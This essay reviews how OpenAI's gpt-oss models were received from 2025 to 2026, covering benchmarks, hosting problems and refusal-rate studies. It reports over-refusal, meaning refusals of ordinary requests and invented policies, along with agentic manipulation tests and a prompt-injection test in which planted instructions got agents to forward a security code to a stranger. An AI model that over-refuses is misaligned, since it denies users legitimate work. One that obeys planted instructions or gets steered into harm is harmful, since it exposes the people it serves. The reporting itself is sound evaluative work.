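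Synthetic data also makes a model safer. If the training text contains nothing harmful, the model has less chance to learn harmful behaviour, and the developer can add as many examples of polite refusals as it likes. Goedecke thought this would have appealed strongly to OpenAI, because it couldn't recall the weights after a scandal. OpenAI also wanted to beat Chinese models on benchmarks. He argued that OpenAI, unlike Meta, didn't need its open model to be good in practice, because it made its money from closed ones.

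Goedecke acknowledged that much of this is guesswork. Sébastien Bubeck did lead the work on Phi, and he left Microsoft for OpenAI at the end of 2024. Goedecke would "bet" that Bubeck helped to make gpt-oss and that its training data was synthetic or heavily filtered, but he had no inside information about either. The model card confirms that OpenAI filtered out harmful material, but doesn't mention synthetic text in pretraining. Ordinary text with a lot of science and code in it could also produce a model that is good at mathematics but poor at answering questions about films.

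Goedecke also predicted that it would take six months, until February 2026, to find out how useful the models were. He expected them to do far better on benchmarks than in practical work.

The LessWrong commenter had already reached that conclusion. They felt that gpt-oss had only the skills needed to match o4-mini on the usual benchmarks, with almost everything else left to decay. Their most interesting evidence was how brittle the model was. A language model can normally continue any text, such as the first half of a news article, but gpt-oss produced gibberish or chatbot-style replies unless the text was in Harmony, the conversation format OpenAI had designed for it. Small changes to that format could also disrupt its output. The commenter joked that it was "the first non-language-model LLM", and expected it to be hard to fine-tune. OpenAI's researchers had fine-tuned it, but they had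 the company's own training system.

Some of the disappointment may have had causes other than benchmark gaming. In emschwartz's thread, BoorishBears blamed the name, saying that "120b" led people to expect a very large model. But gpt-oss-120b uses only about 5 billion parameters at a time, and BoorishBears thought it should perform about as well as a conventional model with 24 billion. Some of the evidence users shared was also weak. One Hacker News user lost enthusiasm after seeing a chart on r/LocalLLaMA that ranked gpt-oss-120b below Qwen3 Coder and GLM-4.5 Air at coding. Others pointed out that the chart came from SVGBench, which tests the ability to draw pictures in code, and that Qwen3 Coder is four times the size.

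The trade news site Techzine ran another informal test, adapted from a set of questions popular on r/LocalLLaMA. gpt-oss-20b made mistakes, but so did Gemma 27B and Anthropic's much larger Claude Sonnet 4.

### The favourable reviews

*OpenAI's new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good* (Willison, 2025) describes running the smaller model on a Mac on launch day, where it used about 12 gigabytes of memory. Willison's standard test is to ask a model for SVG code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. The model reasoned for 0.07 seconds at the lowest of its three reasoning settings and for nearly six minutes at the highest. Both sizes of gpt-oss sometimes made the same coding error, which he had to fix by hand before the picture would display. He also had the smaller model write a version of Space Invaders. He had seen a better one from GLM-4.5 Air, but that model had needed 47 gigabytes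 of memory.

Willison thought OpenAI probably now had the best open-weight models available, though he wanted to see independent benchmarks first. He hadn't yet tested their tool use, which had been his main disappointment with other models he ran at home.

The programmer Taelin was more emphatic, reporting that in first tests gpt-oss-120b clearly beat Kimi K2, DeepSeek's R1 and Qwen 3, and felt closer to o3 than to other open models. It did much better at the high reasoning setting than at lower ones. Taelin admitted that early impressions don't always last, and that the model still couldn't do Taelin's job. In emschwartz's thread, magicalhippo described a database question containing a detail that is obvious to most people. Four other small models, including Phi-4, had missed the detail, but gpt-oss-20b caught it. This is only one question, but it counts slightly against the idea that gpt-oss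 was just another Phi.

The first independent benchmark results were good, but not as good as Willison had hoped. On 6 August, Willison (2025) quoted findings from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines several benchmarks into a single index. gpt-oss-120b was the strongest American open-weight model, but it did not outscore DeepSeek's R1-0528, at 59, or Alibaba's Qwen3 235B 2507, at 64. Both are much larger, and R1 has nearly six times as many parameters. The company also placed gpt-oss-120b ahead of o3-mini and behind o4-mini, whereas OpenAI had claimed "near-parity" with o4-mini on core reasoning tests.

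An index of well-known benchmarks can't settle whether OpenAI had tuned the models to such benchmarks, so less familiar tests are more useful here. In *gpt-oss is actually good. even on less common benchmark*, groupfairnessllm reported results on SATA-Bench, a test by the poster's own team in which every question has at least two correct answers. The larger gpt-oss model did about as well as GPT-4.1, and the smaller one matched R1. However, the smaller model got stuck repeating itself in 11% of its outputs, and it often gave a single answer after identifying several in its reasoning.

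Someone replied that this missed the point of the criticism. They agreed that the models were "unusually 'intelligent'", but objected to their lack of broad knowledge, weak creative writing and "ubiquitous and absurd refusals". They also said that SATA-Bench covers only a few fields, such as law and biomedicine. The two posts are compatible, because gpt-oss could reason well about material it was given, on at least one test that OpenAI was unlikely to have prepared for, and still be a poor choice for writing a story or discussing a film.

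### Faulty hosting

The larger gpt-oss model needs more memory than most home computers have, so many early users relied on inference providers, companies that host open-weight models and sell access to them. Each provider had to adapt its software to a new model and the new Harmony format, and some made mistakes. In *OpenAI GPT-OSS open weights model released*, ndurner passed on a warning from Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience, that performance and correctness could vary between providers.

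Håvard Ihle measured how the choice of hosting provider affected the models' scores on the WeirdML benchmark. He used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different providers. When OpenRouter chose the provider, usually Groq, gpt-oss-120b scored 35.5% and gpt-oss-20b scored 30.0%. When Ihle chose Fireworks instead, they scored 40.2% and 35.9%, so the small model on Fireworks did slightly better than the large one on the default route. Ihle had been getting mediocre results and wondered how much of the models' poor reputation came from bad hosting. He thought they were quite good with the right provider.

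Artificial Analysis then compared providers systematically, running a mathematics competition exam 32 times on each, and found surprisingly large differences (Willison, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, 15 August 2025). Amazon's and Google's services both scored about 10% below the leader on that exam, and Amazon's was also 6.3 points behind on the science test GPQA, according to ndurner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*. The providers' scores later improved.

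Bad hosting probably made some of the early judgments too harsh, especially on coding and mathematics, where a small fault can spoil a long chain of reasoning. It can't explain the low SimpleQA scores, which OpenAI measured itself, or the imaginary length policy, since Theodophilus ran the model on a private server with ten graphics cards.

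## September 2025 to December 2026: refusal rates, use and revised opinions

gpt-oss-120b turns down roughly one everyday request in 23, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection AI is an American startup, and it published the figure in November 2026 alongside Beam, its own open-weight model. Until then the argument had run mostly on examples, since OpenAI's model card gave no over-refusal rate and the users who complained in August 2025 hadn't counted.

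### Refusals in everyday use

Reflection AI took its prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. It kept English prompts from single-turn conversations, removed duplicates and very long texts, and drew 100,000 at random. It then compared 13 open-weight models, using another language model to sort their answers. A "pivot" in the table is an answer that helps with something other than what the user asked for, such as prevention advice.

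| Model | Refused | Refusals per 100,000 | Pivoted | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.3% | 4,300 | 0.5% | 93.6% |
| Muse Glimmer | 4.2% | 4,200 | 1.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 2.3% | 2,300 | 0.9% | 95.7% |
| Beam | 2.3% | 2,300 | 1.1% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7% | 1,700 | 0.6% | 96.5% |

gpt-oss-120b had the highest refusal rate of the 13, about two and a half times DeepSeek V4 Pro's. With this many prompts, chance accounts for only about 0.1 percentage points either way. That is too much to separate gpt-oss-120b from Muse Glimmer, which comes out slightly worse if pivots count as refusals, but far too little to explain the gap with the Chinese models.

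Some of the 4,300 refusals were correct. The WildChat prompts had been filtered for toxic material, but Reflection AI warns that some harmful ones may remain, and a model should refuse those. The grading is also imperfect. On 600 answers to sensitive prompts, the grading model agreed with the majority of human graders 91.5% of the time, and errors at that rate would outnumber the refusals of a model that refuses only 2% or 4% of prompts. Everyday prompts are probably easier to grade, and the same grading model assessed every model's answers, so I would trust the ranking more than the exact percentages.

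The larger problem is that the rivals in the table are about a year newer than gpt-oss. Reflection AI tested none of the models that competed with gpt-oss at launch, such as Kimi K2 or Qwen3 235B. Its figures show that gpt-oss-120b refuses a lot by the standards of late 2026, but not that it refused more than the alternatives developers had in August 2025.

### Sensitive requests

A model can achieve a low refusal rate by answering everything, including harmful requests. Reflection AI tested how the same models handled harmful requests, using 1,500 human-written conversations covering 15 kinds of harm. gpt-oss-120b refused or pivoted on 72% to 95% of the harmful requests, depending on the category, with an unweighted average of 84% across categories. DeepSeek V4 Pro's average was 56%, so some of DeepSeek's advantage on everyday prompts may come from answering things that gpt-oss was right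 to refuse.

The comparison with Qwen 3.8 Max is less favorable to OpenAI. Qwen averages 76% across the 14 categories for which it has a result, not far below gpt-oss-120b, with barely half as many refusals on WildChat. A model can evidently be strict about harmful requests without refusing so many others, at least if it was built a year later.

Gpt-oss was strict about requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Its rate in that category, 88.5%, was the highest of the 13 models, which fits the early complaints about song lyrics. On self-harm its rate was 72.3%, lower than eight of the others.

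Over-refusal should be worst on harmless requests about these same subjects. Beam answered only 81.5% of them, although it refused just 2.3% of WildChat prompts. Reflection AI shows the other models' rates only in a chart, but Beam's results suggest that a low refusal rate on everyday prompts doesn't guarantee a low rate for nurses, novelists or security staff.

Biology is the only sensitive subject with figures for how often gpt-oss refuses both harmful and benign prompts. SecureBio, which had tested the fine-tuned copy for OpenAI before the launch, wrote 398 high-risk prompts that a model should refuse and 144 benign ones that it should answer. Ten of the 13 models refused 35.9% or less of the high-risk prompts, while gpt-oss-120b refused 61.3%. It answered at least 97.7% of the benign ones, so it wrongly refused about three at most. gpt-oss-120b was also one of the three models that graded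 the answers, including its own.

These results look much better than the WildChat ranking because they separate good refusals from bad ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) makes the general case for separating them. It uses 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. Each set keeps the same task but changes the target from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous organism, and then to one from an organism or toxin under the tightest controls. Across 19 models, refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

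Weidener and colleagues scored each model with Youden's J, which in this setting is roughly the refusal rate on risky prompts minus the refusal rate on benign ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. They also found that nine of 18 models often hedged and then helped anyway on the riskiest prompts, which doesn't show up in a count of refusals. They did not test gpt-oss, but the same subtraction on SecureBio's prompts gives gpt-oss-120b at least 0.59 and every Chinese model in that comparison at most 0.36.

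gpt-oss-120b was the model most likely to refuse an everyday question, but it was also among the easiest to talk into a harmful action when working as an agent, using tools to act for someone. Reflection AI had a simulated malicious user begin with a legitimate task and steer each model towards a harmful one over up to 15 turns. gpt-oss-120b went along 47.0% of the time, compared with 13.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 12.8% for Qwen 3.8 Max.

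### What people kept the models for

Opinion of gpt-oss improved among people who ran it on their own machines. Faulty hosting had given many people a poor first impression, and OpenAI had published tests to check that an installation worked properly. In August 2025 Willison ran one of these tests on a MacBook. It was a mathematics exam of 30 questions, each asked eight times, and took about three and a half hours. On 10 October he called gpt-oss-20b "a very good model" after seeing a video of it running on an Android phone with 16 gigabytes of memory.

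A Hacker News thread that October asked who was using open models for coding at home. lreeves, who ran a server with GPUs, said the best local setup so far was gpt-oss-120b with the coding assistant Aider. embedding-shape mainly used the two gpt-oss models and connected the larger one to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, for "mindless work". Both users had chosen to run models locally, so they were praising gpt-oss as good for its size, not as equal to the best hosted models.

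Another commenter in the thread gave gpt-oss-120b a 50-question quiz and a searchable copy of Google's cloud documentation. The model took over an hour on an ordinary desktop with an old graphics card and got 47 right. ChatGPT got 46 in six minutes, and the other local models the commenter had tried, all small, got fewer than half. This is only one quiz, but it supports the defence that a model can do well with limited knowledge if it can look things up.

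Results still depended on how the model was installed. *AI-assisted annotations*, a digest of the thread written with Claude, describes a user who got worse results from the larger model than from the smaller one because they were using a copy whose weights someone had converted from OpenAI's four-bit format to an eight-bit one.

Other users never changed their minds. In *OpenAI: GPT OSS 120B for free or as base "auto" model?*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, one developer called gpt-oss a "trash model" with the "highest rejection rate" and said GLM, Llama Maverick and Qwen3-Coder were better at coding. Another tried it on an agent project and found it missed obvious things and repeated itself. In April 2026 a user on Google's developer forum asked, in *Is anyone using GPT-OSS 120B?*, why it felt useless. The person who replied recommended it for trying out agent workflows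 cheaply, but not for writing code.

These reports conflict on coding, and the users gave too little detail to say why. Hosting could explain some of the conflict, and so could expectations, since people in the Cursor thread were comparing the model with whatever else was available in a hosted tool. The reports agree more on the model's other strengths. AI-RADAR's *GPT-OSS*, a short item from March 2026, describes an enthusiast who was puzzled that such an old model still held up against newer ones, and credits its speed and its handling of tools. Opinion did not recover in the same way among people who wanted stories or general knowledge.

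### Goedecke's prediction

Goedecke had said it would be clear by February 2026 whether the models were much better on benchmarks than in real work. His prediction that they would be was partly right. The Cursor users' experience matched it, and the praise came mostly from people using the models for technical tasks, which the benchmarks also favour.

He was less right about how opinion would change. He had expected gpt-oss to follow Microsoft's Phi models from enthusiasm to disappointment, but among people who ran it locally the change was closer to the reverse, from early derision to some lasting loyalty. Its early scores weren't always spectacular either. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025), an academic comparison of eight open models from August, puts gpt-oss in the middle. In April 2026, two months after his deadline, the AI newsletter Latent.Space ranked gpt-oss-20b sixth among models to run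 locally. The newsletter said it was not the mainstream "winner" but that people increasingly recommended it as a practical option.

Nobody seems to have properly tested Goedecke's prediction by comparing how much gpt-oss and its rivals each drop in performance from benchmarks to real work. Without that comparison, the fairest reading is that Goedecke identified a real weakness but underestimated how many people had work it didn't affect.

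### A classifier with the developer's own rules

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI released two more open-weight models, fine-tuned versions of the originals in the same two sizes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes them as classifiers, which label text instead of holding a conversation. A developer supplies a written policy and a piece of text, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy, then gives a verdict. For instance, a gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and change it the next day without retraining the model.

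OpenAI built the gpt-oss-safeguard models on the approach behind Safety Reasoner, a tool it uses on its own services and trained by rewarding a model for reaching the same judgments as human experts. In OpenAI's internal test, gpt-oss-safeguard beat both the original gpt-oss and the much larger GPT-5 reasoning model. The test counted an answer as correct only if the model got every one of several policies right. OpenAI acknowledged that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that reasoning about every post is slow and expensive.

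gpt-oss-safeguard was useful for people who moderate websites because it can flag a message or an answer. It can't make gpt-oss-120b answer a request that the model would refuse, and OpenAI did not change the original models, so the release didn't help users whose chat model wouldn't name a song.

The design avoids one cause of the strangest refusals, because gpt-oss-safeguard is given the policy as input and doesn't have to recall it from training. In principle, a developer could remove the refusals from a version of gpt-oss and use the classifier to screen requests to it, so that only the developer's own rules applied. That would address the complaint about invented policies, but the developer would have to run two models and give up the built-in protection.

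### Standing among open models

OpenAI does not appear to have released a successor to the two chat models. In April 2026 it still called them its "new open-weight language models" on its Hugging Face page, and in November gpt-oss-120b was the only OpenAI model in Reflection AI's comparisons.

By then rivals had moved ahead of gpt-oss-120b, by more on some tasks than on others. Reflection AI tested 11 models on two sets of office-style agent tasks, such as dealing with email. On the first set, gpt-oss-120b completed 75.3%, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each completed 93.8%. On the second, it completed 78.3% and the best model 85.0%, a difference of four tasks out of 60. That is respectable for an old model that uses about 5 billion parameters at a time, compared with 23 billion for Beam.

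gpt-oss-120b was much less secure. When Reflection AI planted an instruction in the material the agent had to read, such as one to forward a security code to a stranger, gpt-oss-120b followed it in 32.5% of cases on the first set and 38.6% on the second. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 0.9% and 2.3%. Adding a short warning to the model's instructions cut the rates for gpt-oss-120b to 5.2% and 11.6%, still the highest of the group. People who liked it for cheap agents would need to be careful about what those agents read.

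OpenAI was still using gpt-oss-120b in August 2026, to demonstrate its first custom chip. In *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), it reported that the chip did about 1.9 times as much work per kilowatt as an Nvidia system when running the model. This is almost no evidence of how good the model's answers are, because the benchmark measures how fast and how cheaply a chip produces text. OpenAI also ran it on DeepSeek's R1, an even older model. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis checked output quality only to confirm that each model scored about the same on a school mathematics test as it did on Nvidia chips.

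### Why developers chose Chinese models

Chinese models had meanwhile taken over much of the market for open weights. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's figures exclude models that people run on their own machines, where gpt-oss had its most loyal users.

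Some critics said refusals were driving developers to these models. One developer in the Cursor forum thread fits that description, but complained just as much about gpt-oss's coding. Another user there wanted GLM 4.5 instead of gpt-oss because it was "truly excellent" and just as cheap, and didn't mention refusals.

The timing doesn't support the refusal theory either. On 30 July 2025, six days before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Willison had already written that it was "undeniable" that the best open-weight models came from Chinese labs.

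Refusals could still have mattered in ways this evidence would miss, since a developer who calls a model excellent may partly mean that it answers requests. Mozilla surveyed 1,411 developers about their difficulties with open models, and they most often named computing costs (27%), security and compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%). Refusals weren't among the options, so the survey didn't measure how many would have picked them. Developers who liked gpt-oss apart from its refusals could also use an uncensored variant, which was easier than switching to another model. Latent.Space noted that people were recommending gpt-oss-20b partly for these variants.
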